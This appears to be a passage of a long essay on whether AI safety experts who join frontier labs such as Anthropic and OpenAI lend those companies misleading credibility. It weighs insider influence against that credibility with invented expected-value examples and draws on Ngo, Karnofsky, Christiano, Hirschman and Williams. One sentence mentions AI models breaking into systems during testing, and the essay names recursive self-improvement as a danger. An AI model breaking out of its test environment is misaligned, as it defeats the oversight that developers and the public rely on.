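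Coxon wasn't a safety specialist and few people outside the industry had heard of him, so his name had never lent Anthropic much credibility. He had contributed by helping to build the models. But his case shows how a reputation for safety can help a company recruit. In PBS News Hour's *AI researcher says companies are ignoring catastrophic risks* (2026), the *Wall Street Journal* reporter who interviewed him said that he had moved from OpenAI to Anthropic because of its reputation for safety. Within months he had decided that no company could do this work safely.

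This supports the critics' claim about recruitment, and the reputation drew him to work on making models more capable rather than safer. But it is one case, and he was already doing the same work for a rival. It also shows that a recruit can quickly correct a mistaken impression from inside, which most outsiders can't do.

According to Axios' *Scoop*, he said he had been at Anthropic for only four months and had left two months before his first shares would have vested. That made it hard to accuse him of promoting the company. He still held shares in OpenAI, but his accusations covered OpenAI too, so he was arguing against that interest as well.

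Coxon's criticism of Anthropic was narrower than the headlines suggested. He told Axios that he hadn't seen the company compromise safety to keep up with competitors. He feared that it would, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* similarly reported that he had called the companies' safety work inadequate to the pressure on it, but not fake.

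Senior colleagues usually say nothing in public when an employee resigns in this way, but this time several agreed. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment research, wrote that people there "really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and that he personally put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He believed Anthropic was trying its best, but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and wasn't clearly on track to get one. The year before, Carlsmith had named Hubinger as someone whose decision to work at Anthropic seemed right.

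Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that more senior employees tended to be more concerned. He said that companies kept building because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible rivals, and that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are "gambling with our lives"*). A third Anthropic researcher, Joe Benton, called Coxon's account "broadly accurate".

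Hubinger's figure was a personal estimate about future systems. He thought the risk from current models was low and the danger would come from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build ever more capable successors. Marks also had in mind the recent break-ins by AI models during testing, which involved several developers, not only OpenAI.

More than 100 million people or accounts saw Coxon's announcement within days. In *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, Lichtenberg (2026) compared this with 6.1 million views for Jan Leike's resignation from OpenAI in 2024 and about 1 million for Mrinank Sharma's from Anthropic in February 2026. Leike and Sharma had both worked on safety and given similar warnings.

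One explanation is that colleagues who still worked at Anthropic confirmed what Coxon said. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) argued that their confirmation turned one man's claim into a disclosure. Lichtenberg thought the timing mattered more, since the public had turned against the industry's data centres earlier that year, and warned that a claim's popularity isn't evidence for it. People may believe a claim because they keep hearing it, whether or not it is true. The confirmation probably helped, but it can't be the whole explanation, because Geoffrey Hinton, who had far more standing than anyone at Anthropic, gave much the same warning in 2023.

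### Did the candour remove Anthropic's cover?

Most of what Hubinger's post said should already have been familiar. Ten months earlier, Carlsmith had published a double-digit estimate of the probability of catastrophe and said that Anthropic had no adequate plan. But in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, Newport, a computer scientist who often writes about AI, called the posts by Hubinger and Marks stunning. The Next Web thought that nobody senior at Anthropic had been so frank before. If people who follow the industry closely were surprised, the earlier disclaimers hadn't reached many people.

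Newport's reaction is good evidence that candour can destroy trust. He didn't share the engineers' fears, because he doubted that systems like today's could become superintelligent, but he was angry that they meant to keep building something they believed might kill everyone. He called a proposed boycott of Anthropic's and OpenAI's consumer products a good start and suggested that Congress might act next.

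Politicians also responded. Senator Ted Cruz called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders was already working on a bill to pause AI development. In Britain, the politician Darren Jones called for an international treaty on superintelligence. City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push* reported that he wrote that the debate ranged from fears for humanity to accusations of marketing hype, and that governments had to step in either way. For a few weeks, at least, these experts' statements seem to have made lawmakers less complacent, the opposite of the effect that critics of safety experts worry about most.

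But there is also evidence that the episode made Anthropic look more honest than its rivals. Coxon had written that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", whereas people at Anthropic understood them well. A reader choosing between the two companies could take his resignation as a recommendation of Anthropic, even though he had just left it. The Next Web praised Hubinger for describing the problem honestly instead of pretending that Anthropic had it under control.

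Anthropic made use of this. Its spokesperson said that it had "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and had "always been transparent" about unprecedented risks, City AM reported. Amodei went further, telling CNN that he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, according to paddo. He also told CBS that "for too long the industry lied" about the risks, a line quoted in the headline of CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei* (2026). By saying that his own industry lied, Amodei invites people to believe that he is now telling the truth.

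David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had long argued that Anthropic's warnings were a way to promote its models and shape regulation in its favour. The reporter on PBS News Hour observed that Coxon's departure didn't fit that theory well, because he had given up his chance to profit. The theory is harder to rule out for the colleagues who stayed and kept their shares.

The two readings conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different kinds of trust. Hubinger gave people a reason to believe what Anthropic's safety staff say, but also a reason to doubt that the company can control what it builds. Cover consists of trust in that control, so the posts reduced Anthropic's cover among readers who took them literally. They increased it only among people who assumed that a company with such honest employees must also be careful.

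They also changed what outsiders can infer from Hubinger's staying at Anthropic. Before September 2026, someone might have thought that he, as head of alignment research, would leave if the company had no workable plan. Now everyone can see that he would stay, at least for a time, so his staying is no evidence that a workable plan exists.

The company was less outspoken with investors. Its stock market prospectus does warn of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported the following month in *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction*. But a prospectus has to list anything that might hurt the share price, and Mowshowitz found that this one mentioned the risk to human survival only briefly and treated alignment mostly as a routine engineering matter. An investor who read only the prospectus would be less worried than someone who had read Hubinger's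 two or three sentences.

The prospectus also showed that the agreement between Coxon and his former employer had changed little. Coxon had said that a temporary ban on making models more capable might be necessary. Amodei wanted to slow the pace without halting training, and by Mowshowitz's reading, Anthropic would do most of that only if the whole industry did too. Mowshowitz also concluded that recursive self-improvement, which Hubinger had named as his main fear, was the core of Anthropic's business plan.

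## Does influence from inside justify the credibility it costs?

Hubinger and Marks kept working at Anthropic after publicly accepting much of Coxon's criticism. Insiders who concede that much usually defend themselves by pointing to the good they can do. The argument is that an expert's influence lowers the risk of catastrophe by more than the credibility she lends the company raises it, and that she has no better use for her time. If both claims are true, her joining makes everyone safer.

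### Adding up influence and cover

The argument compares a future in which she joins with one in which she stays outside:

net benefit = gain from influence − cost of cover − cost of lost criticism

Each item is a probability multiplied by a change in the risk of catastrophe. In an invented example, a developer offers an expert a board seat. If she accepts, she has a 10 percent chance of winning a reform that would cut the risk by 0.5 percentage points, which lowers the expected risk by 0.05 points. There is a 2 percent chance that her presence reassures lawmakers enough that they block a law that would have cut the risk by 2 points, which raises the expected risk by 0.04 points. She also gives up a 1 percent chance of securing the same law through public criticism from outside, which raises it by another 0.02. Overall, accepting the seat raises the expected risk by 0.01 points (0.04 + 0.02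 − 0.05).

Modest changes to the numbers reverse it:

| Change to the example | Net benefit, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| None | −0.01 |
| The chance of the reform is 15 percent | +0.015 |
| The chance that cover blocks the law is 1 percent | +0.01 |
| She can still criticise the company as effectively as an outsider | +0.01 |
| The law would cut the risk by only 1 point | +0.02 |

With eight billion people at stake, a hundredth of a percentage point of risk (one chance in ten thousand) is equivalent to 800,000 deaths on average, so it matters a great deal whether the net effect is a small gain or a small loss. But nobody can estimate these chances to within a factor of two, and an error that large is often enough to turn a gain into a loss.

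The calculation also depends on who would take the seat if she refused it. If another safety expert would have had a 6 percent chance of winning the same reform, compared with her 10 percent, she adds only 4 percentage points. She should likewise count only the additional harm done by lending her credibility, because the other expert would have reassured lawmakers too.

### Karnofsky's case for insiders

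Hoffman had criticised Karnofsky's seat on OpenAI's board in 2017. Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025, and in an interview recorded that July, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that a company at the frontier of AI can reduce risk in ways nobody else can.

A company can develop safety measures cheap enough for its rivals to copy. Anthropic's examples include classifiers that make it much harder to trick a model into giving dangerous answers, and a system for tracking how people use a model while protecting their privacy. If a measure removes 0.1 points of risk at one company and four equally dangerous rivals adopt it too, it removes 0.5 points in total.

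A leading company can also try out policies that regulators might later require, which makes it harder for other companies to call those policies impractical. And because it works with the most capable models, it can gather evidence about what those models do and share it publicly.

Karnofsky thought many AI developers didn't believe in the dangers or didn't mind them, so he rejected the common idea that everyone in AI would like to slow down and keeps going only because the others do. He expected that if everyone who shared his worries stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow only slightly, because the remaining developers would take the investment and much of the talent. He would have welcomed the slower pace but thought the world would be worse off overall.

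This is a good case for doing safety work at a developer, but a weaker one for lending the developer credibility, because the company can use an engineer's classifier without publicising her involvement. An expert's reputation matters most when the company publishes evidence of danger, since people are more likely to believe a warning from someone they already trust. Experts who build safety measures or test policies could do most of their good with very little publicity.

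Karnofsky also said that, as far as he could tell, nobody could get the risk really low without government policy playing an important part. If so, laws matter a lot, and even a small chance that the credibility an expert lends a developer will delay one could outweigh much useful technical work.

Holden Karnofsky's marriage to Daniela Amodei gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic, and 80,000 Hours pointed out that nobody could see him as independent, wherever he worked. That stake doesn't refute his reasons for working at Anthropic, but people who estimate the value of their own influence often have a lot to lose if the estimate is low.

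### Can insiders trust their own estimates?

Richard Ngo worked at DeepMind before joining OpenAI in 2021. In *What just happened?* (Ngo, 2026), he argues that safety researchers did a great deal to speed up AI while believing they were making it safer. He isn't confident that speeding it up was bad for the world, but he thinks people who tend to achieve the opposite of their stated goals shouldn't have much power.

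Ngo blames a habit of justifying each decision by its marginal effect, the difference it makes if everyone else's behaviour stays the same. Nobody can observe what would have happened otherwise, so someone who wants a prestigious job can nearly always imagine a future in which taking it helps. He compares this person to an investor who knows the stock market is in a bubble but expects to sell before it bursts. The investor may be right, but people in that position usually fool themselves, and meanwhile the investor's money makes the bubble bigger.

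Ngo's main example is the "overhang" argument that using up easy improvements in AI early would make later progress slower and safer. Different people used it to defend faster work on algorithms, more investment and more public attention, each assuming that something else would hold progress back. Ngo remembers Sam Altman telling him that faster progress would prevent a build-up of unused computing power. He later heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would produce far more computing power.

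Even a small bias of this kind can do harm. In the invented example, an expert who puts her chance of winning the reform at 15 percent when it is really 10 will expect a gain when she should expect a loss.

Outsiders can deceive themselves too. One reader told Ngo that his attacks on the safety field had won him plenty of respect, so he might also be following incentives. Another agreed that rationalisation was common but saw no good alternative to reasoning about consequences, since a rule strict enough to exclude every rationalised plan would also exclude many good ones. The second objection is strong. Ngo's argument is a reason to distrust close results and to ask someone with nothing at stake to check the numbers, but it doesn't settle what an expert should do when the benefit is large and clear.

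In a reply, someone who joined DeepMind's communications and policy staff in 2018 describes both how the company used its experts as cover and how insiders influenced it. According to this account, DeepMind coached researchers to dismiss existential risk as science fiction when asked about it, and to add that its AI would be safe by design because a team of expert researchers was building it. It took months of internal lobbying to relax this policy, after which the safety team could publish more. This was a real change, though part of it was permission to say what outsiders could already say.

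### The effectiveness trap

James Thomson, an East Asia specialist in the State Department and the White House, left government in 1966. He described a similar problem, which he called the effectiveness trap, in "How Could Vietnam Happen?" in *The Atlantic* in 1968. Many officials had doubts about the Vietnam War but kept quiet to preserve their "effectiveness", meaning their standing with the people who made decisions. They gave way on one issue so that colleagues would listen to them on the next. They stayed in their jobs for the same reason, since resigning would mean losing even a small chance of preventing something worse.

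Thomson also described how the government domesticated its dissenters by making them feel at home. When George Ball, the under secretary of state, began to express doubts about the war, his colleagues encouraged him to act as their devil's advocate. They asked him to speak from time to time and then continued to escalate. Thomson supposed that Ball felt he had fought for what was right, while the others felt they had given the case for peace a full hearing. Thomson admitted that he had enjoyed being called the "favorite dove" of his superior at the White House.

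A safety expert on a developer's board could easily end up like Ball. Her objections might reassure both the public and her fellow directors that the board had considered the danger. But Thomson acknowledged that the war might have escalated faster if Ball had kept silent or left sooner, so a domesticated dissenter may still be useful.

The trap reduces the first item in the sum, the value of the expert's influence. Suppose she plans to make five serious objections, each with a 2 percent chance of winning the reform. Her total chance is about 10 percent, and her influence is worth 0.05 points. If she makes only one objection because she is saving her influence for later, her chance falls to 2 percent and her influence is worth 0.01 points. The company gets the same credibility from her either way, so the net loss grows from 0.01 to 0.05 points.

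### Christiano's first years at OpenAI

Paul Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021. He was one of the most respected thinkers about AI risk and had correctly predicted that AI would improve more gradually than some others in the field expected. Ngo argues that people treated Christiano's good judgement as evidence for OpenAI's strategy, and that Christiano did nothing to correct them. Ngo could find no public criticism of OpenAI by Christiano from those years, only an endorsement of its safety team.

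Christiano seems to have privately disagreed with an important part of the strategy. Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, pushed for larger language models, partly by arguing that safety research needed them. By Ngo's account, Christiano opposed this internally. But in a passage about GPT-2, Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine* names Christiano among those who favoured "aggressive scaling". Christiano later told Ngo that he hadn't supported it. So Mallaby, who had studied the period in detail, concluded that Christiano had backed a policy he apparently opposed.

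Christiano once proposed a test of integrity: choose as though everyone will know that you are the kind of person who makes that choice. Ngo thinks the test misses the case that matters most here. If everyone knows that an expert never criticises her employer, they won't read anything into her silence, so the company benefits when they don't know. Ngo added that he and most of his colleagues had behaved no better, and that he had singled out Christiano as the most influential.

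Christiano has published a defence of his research from those years, but not of his silence. He helped to develop reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's answers and the model is then trained to give the kind they prefer. OpenAI later used RLHF in ChatGPT, which brought large amounts of money into AI. In *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (Christiano, 2023), he argued that ChatGPT would have had much the same effect if OpenAI had trained it on examples of good conversations instead. He also thought the OpenAI team that built ChatGPT would probably have developed RLHF, or something equally good, if he and his colleagues had not.

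A critic in the comments guessed that ChatGPT had sped up AI as much as $10 billion of extra investment would have. Christiano replied that if the world was investing $200 billion to $500 billion in AI, this was an increase of 2 to 5 percent, which might bring human-level AI forward by one or two weeks. He estimated that the whole release had brought it forward by one to four weeks. The critic thought the extra investment was three to five times as harmful as ordinary AI investment, and raised the $10 billion guess by half when analysts reported that ChatGPT had reached 100 million users in two months.

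Ngo found Christiano's defence suspect because it left out OpenAI's own evidence. The company had reported that its human judges preferred a small model trained with RLHF to a model over 100 times larger trained without it. Ngo later accepted that this comparison could greatly exaggerate RLHF's benefit, because OpenAI had trained the small model to please those judges.

Another commenter objected that if others would have invented RLHF anyway, Christiano's work on it had done no good either. Christiano answered that doing something sooner, or in a different way, still matters. That is true of the harm as well as the good. A reader of Ngo's essay called it "a kind of accounting fraud" to credit safety research with its good effects while assuming the bad ones would have happened anyway.

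Marks, whose team at Anthropic works on overseeing AI systems that are hard for people to check, gave Ngo the most detailed reply. He said he would have made most of the same choices as Christiano, so he would have to rethink his career if those choices had made things worse. But he didn't think Ngo had shown this. He argued that today's AI models could be much more dangerous than they are, and that Ngo had examined the downsides of alignment research more carefully than its benefits.

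Marks also applied the complaint about credibility to his own job. A recruiter for an AI company could tell an engineer that taking any job there would support safety work like his. Marks thought the complaint made a lot of sense, but he preferred not to denounce or promote groups in public because he wanted readers to take his writing at face value. Ngo replied that his deeper worry was whether people like Marks were using reasoning that pressure could easily distort.

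After he left OpenAI, Christiano had a further reason to be quiet. *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* listed him among more than 500 former employees who might have signed agreements not to criticise the company. He first addressed this publicly in September 2026, when readers of his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board* asked about it, and confirmed that he had signed the standard agreement. One reader had worried that the agreement made him less likely to blow the whistle in future, but found his explanation reasonable. The agreement can't explain why he said so little while he was at OpenAI, because he signed it when he left.

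The new appointment disappointed Ngo, and he resigned his membership of Constellation, an AI safety research centre, because he thought Christiano's worldview was the biggest influence on its broader strategy. Another reader thought that some people should specialise in talking sense to powerful institutions and say less in public, while others stay independent. This division of labour seems sensible as long as enough respected people stay outside these institutions and the public knows who has taken which role.

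### Leaving as a form of influence

In *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970), the economist Albert Hirschman distinguished two responses to an organisation that is getting worse. Members can leave (exit) or stay and complain (voice). Voice is stronger when the people in charge think the complainer might leave. Hirschman drew on Thomson's account to explain why the official doves had so little effect on the war. Once their colleagues knew that the doves would object and then stay, they could predict the objections and discount them.

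Hirschman also saw why it is hard to leave an organisation that endangers everyone. A customer who stops buying a bad brand of soap no longer has to put up with it, but an official who resigns still has to live with the war, and an AI researcher who resigns is no safer from AI. As the danger grows, she becomes more convinced that she has to stay to prevent the worst. Hirschman didn't think staying was always a mistake. When a government could do catastrophic harm, he saw some value in officials too spineless to resign early, because a few sensible people would still be in government when the crisis came.

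The chance to act in a crisis is probably the best argument for an expert to stay in a position after repeated defeats. It holds only if the expert will recognise the crisis and act on it. OpenAI's directors did act in 2023 when they fired Sam Altman, but the company reinstated him within days.

Leaving a developer can also bring publicity that a lifelong outsider would never get. Jan Kulveit, who belongs to an alignment research group in Prague, told Ngo that in 2023 his group had thought of several ways to make language models more capable and deliberately not pursued them. Hardly anyone gave the group credit for this, and it struggled to keep staff and raise money. Daniel Kokotajlo, whom Ngo praises for his integrity, became famous because he had worked at OpenAI and then left. If he had been more cautious and never joined, he might have had no audience for his warnings.

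The calculation should therefore include the value of a possible resignation. If the expert's departure would have a 1 percent chance of securing the 2-point law, the option to resign is worth 0.02 points, which turns the original loss of 0.01 into a gain of 0.01. But the option only has this value if she is willing to resign and can afford to. According to *OpenAI Exodus*, the shares that Kokotajlo gave up to avoid signing a non-disparagement agreement made up 85 percent of his family's net worth.

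Some employees might prefer to refuse harmful work and wait for the company to fire them. A commenter in *They fired him because he refused to help AI capabilities* doubted that this would achieve much, because a company has little reason to make a martyr of an employee when it can give her less important work and leave her feeling awkward. If she does safety research, the company may be glad to keep her. Another commenter thought that staff had more impact when they protested while still employed, but that a loud resignation would be even more effective.

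Marks was sceptical of using a job as political leverage. He expected employees' bargaining power to shrink quickly as AI systems took over more of the research. In his experience, Anthropic's leaders responded to good arguments rather than to pressure from staff, though he conceded that if they had fooled him, they would probably fool newcomers too. His account is first-hand evidence that insiders can have influence, but it also suggests that outside researchers' evidence might persuade the same leaders just as well.

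### Choosing for more than one person

Ngo suggests that people who can't trust their marginal reasoning should choose as though they were deciding for many others. He thinks someone who follows this rule would be much less likely to join an unethical organisation to limit the harm it does.

The invented example shows why the rule might help. Suppose that cover has a 1 percent chance of blocking the law, so that one expert lowers the risk by 0.01 points by joining. Now suppose that 20 experts join, each with her own independent chance of affecting the reform and the law. They can win the reform only once, and their combined chance of doing so is 88 percent, which lowers the risk by 0.44 points. There is an 18 percent chance that their cover blocks the law, and an 18 percent chance that their criticism from outside would have secured it. Each of these raises the risk by 0.36 points. Together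 the 20 experts raise the risk by almost 0.3 points, although each could show that she would lower it if she were the only one to join.

With these numbers, having three insiders is best. Marginal reasoning would correctly lead a fourth expert to stay outside if she knew about the other three. It fails when every expert reasons as if she were the first to join. The result also depends on all 20 pursuing the same reform. If they all pursued different reforms, each expert's influence would be worth a full point and joining would be justified again. Karnofsky listed 39 projects he wanted people to take on, so there may be room for many insiders.

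Karnofsky had considered this kind of rule and rejected it for the AI race. He agreed that people should apply it to littering, where everyone is better off if nobody litters. But most AI developers don't share his fears, so he saw little connection between his decision about leaving the race and theirs. He told 80,000 Hours that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted if it dropped out.

Karnofsky is right that rival companies wouldn't follow him out, but Ngo is thinking mainly of the safety field, where people trust one another's judgement and copy one another's career choices. A respected expert who joins a company may lead others to do the same, and the field could lose its independent critics even if no single departure makes much difference.

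Hannah Arendt raised a related question about a far worse case in *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship* (1964). Many Germans who had kept their posts under the Nazis said afterwards that they had stayed to prevent something worse. Arendt objected that people who choose the lesser evil "forget very quickly that they chose evil". She thought the regime had exploited the argument. It introduced its measures against Jews gradually, and at each stage people cooperated because refusing would supposedly make things worse, until nothing worse was possible. She asked readers to imagine what would have happened if enough people had withdrawn their support.

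Nothing an AI developer has done resembles those crimes, and a company can replace its advisers more easily than a state can replace its officials. But people's standards could gradually fall in any organization. An expert who always compares her company with its most reckless rival may, after a few years, accept practices she would have refused when she joined.

Holly Elmore, who leads the US branch of the campaign group PauseAI, has given up on inside influence. She had long told safety researchers they were deluded to think they could change an AI company's values from within. Then she decided she had been making the same mistake by trying to change the effective altruism movement from within. She announced that she would no longer treat people at AI companies as part of the safety effort or be friends with them, though she would still help anyone who wanted to leave or pass on damaging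 information.

If many people followed her example, companies would find it harder to benefit from the safety field's reputation, because the field would openly disown anyone who joined them. But she could also alienate people who largely agree with her. One reader who had given PauseAI $30,000 objected to being dismissed along with everyone else. Another cited a survey of Effective Altruism Forum users in which only 5 percent wanted to speed up AI and 60 percent wanted a ban, an immediate pause or a pause once AI reached some threshold. Her supporters replied that wanting a pause means little if you stay friendly with the companies that prevent one. Her offer to help informants also shows that she, too, has a use for people inside the companies.

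### Does a good result cancel the wrong?

Even if joining would clearly do more good than harm, the philosopher Bernard Williams would have doubted that this settles the question. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), he imagined George, an unemployed chemist with small children and poor health. An older colleague can get George a job researching chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons, but the colleague points out that if he refuses, the job will go to someone with no scruples, who will pursue the research more eagerly. George's wife sees nothing particularly wrong with the work.

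Judged by consequences, George should obviously accept, because his family would have an income and the research would go more slowly. Williams thought this answer was probably wrong, and that even if it were right, it couldn't be that obvious. A person's deepest commitments make up much of who he is. A theory that requires him to drop them whenever other people's plans make that useful treats him as a means of producing results and attacks his integrity.

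George's situation is close to that of a safety researcher whose employer would otherwise hire someone less careful. But George disapproves of the weapons whoever makes them, whereas many safety researchers want advanced AI to exist if people can control it. George would also help mainly by working slowly, while a researcher who hopes to make AI safer can act on her commitments by working hard. Williams's objection therefore applies best to people like Carlsmith, who think no company should be building superintelligence. Even Carlsmith might say that reducing the danger is the commitment he cares about most.

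Williams thought consequences sometimes outweigh principles. In a companion example, a captain will shoot twenty prisoners unless a traveller called Jim shoots one of them, and Williams thought Jim should probably do it. But Jim would still have killed someone, and it would be strange if he felt nothing afterwards.

The same may be true of an expert who joins a company for good reasons. Lepora and Goodin would still call her complicit, while Gardner might not, but they disagree less than it seems. On both views, the people she helped to mislead have lost something, because a false impression led them to trust the company, and perhaps to work for it or leave it unregulated.

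Her position is easier to defend than Jim's in one respect, because the man Jim shoots gains nothing, whereas a lower risk of catastrophe benefits nearly everyone, including the people she misled. But that benefit doesn't give them back the chance to decide for themselves. If she was right that the good of joining outweighed the harm, she needn't feel guilty about joining, but she should regret having misled them. She also still owes them a correction, preferably one that reaches the same lawmakers and recruits as the original impression. She can often begin correcting it while she still has the seat, so the benefits of joining don't excuse her from trying.

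### Terms for accepting a seat

An expert can improve the trade-off between influence and credibility by negotiating before she joins. She should first ask for real powers, such as a veto over releases or a right to see safety evidence before the company acts on it, because they increase her chance of winning a reform. She should also make sure the company can't quietly take them away. According to a passage quoted under Christiano's *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI nonprofit board*, OpenAI's agreement with California's attorney general includes a simple protection against this. The foundation must give the attorney general advance notice of any material change to its safety committee's authority.

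Freedom to dissent in public reduces both harms. The expert can keep making the case for a law, and outsiders are less likely to mistake her presence for approval. She needs a written guarantee of this freedom that lasts after she leaves. It may reduce her influence, because colleagues tell less to someone who might repeat it. In the invented example, the freedom is still worth having. If her chance of winning the reform falls from 10 to 7 percent, while the chance that the cover she provides blocks the law falls to 1 percent and the chance that losing her criticism matters falls to a quarter of a percent, the loss of 0.01 points becomes a gain of 0.01.

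She should also say in advance what would make her resign. Carlsmith's conditions were too loose for outsiders to apply, so she should name a specific event, such as the release of a model that has failed a particular test. A stated condition also protects her from the effectiveness trap, since she can't keep postponing the fight without breaking her word. Ngo similarly proposes that people facing any difficult career decision state which beliefs it depends on and, if those beliefs turn out to be false, admit it or explain why they no longer matter. Because the company could pass the named test and still do something worse, she should add that she may resign for other reasons. Several experts who agree on the same condition would put more pressure on the company, as the joint resignations at Axon showed.

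A published record would let other people check an expert's estimate of her own influence. It could list the questions she raised, the company's answers and what changed as a result. Some of this would have to wait, because directors speak less freely when they expect their words to be published, and security problems need fixing before anyone describes them publicly. An annual summary, with details published two or three years later, would avoid most of these difficulties.

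Finally, she needs a fixed date for deciding whether to stay. Without one, she can always find a reason to wait for the next model or the next board meeting. Before she starts, she should write down what she expects to achieve by that date, and ask someone with no shares or friends in the company to compare it with the record. If she expected a 10 percent chance of a reform each year, three years without one would be only weak evidence against her estimate, because that would happen 73 percent of the time even if the estimate was right. So she should also set smaller goals that she expects to meet, such as seeing every major safety report before a release. If she misses most of those, she probably overestimated her influence.
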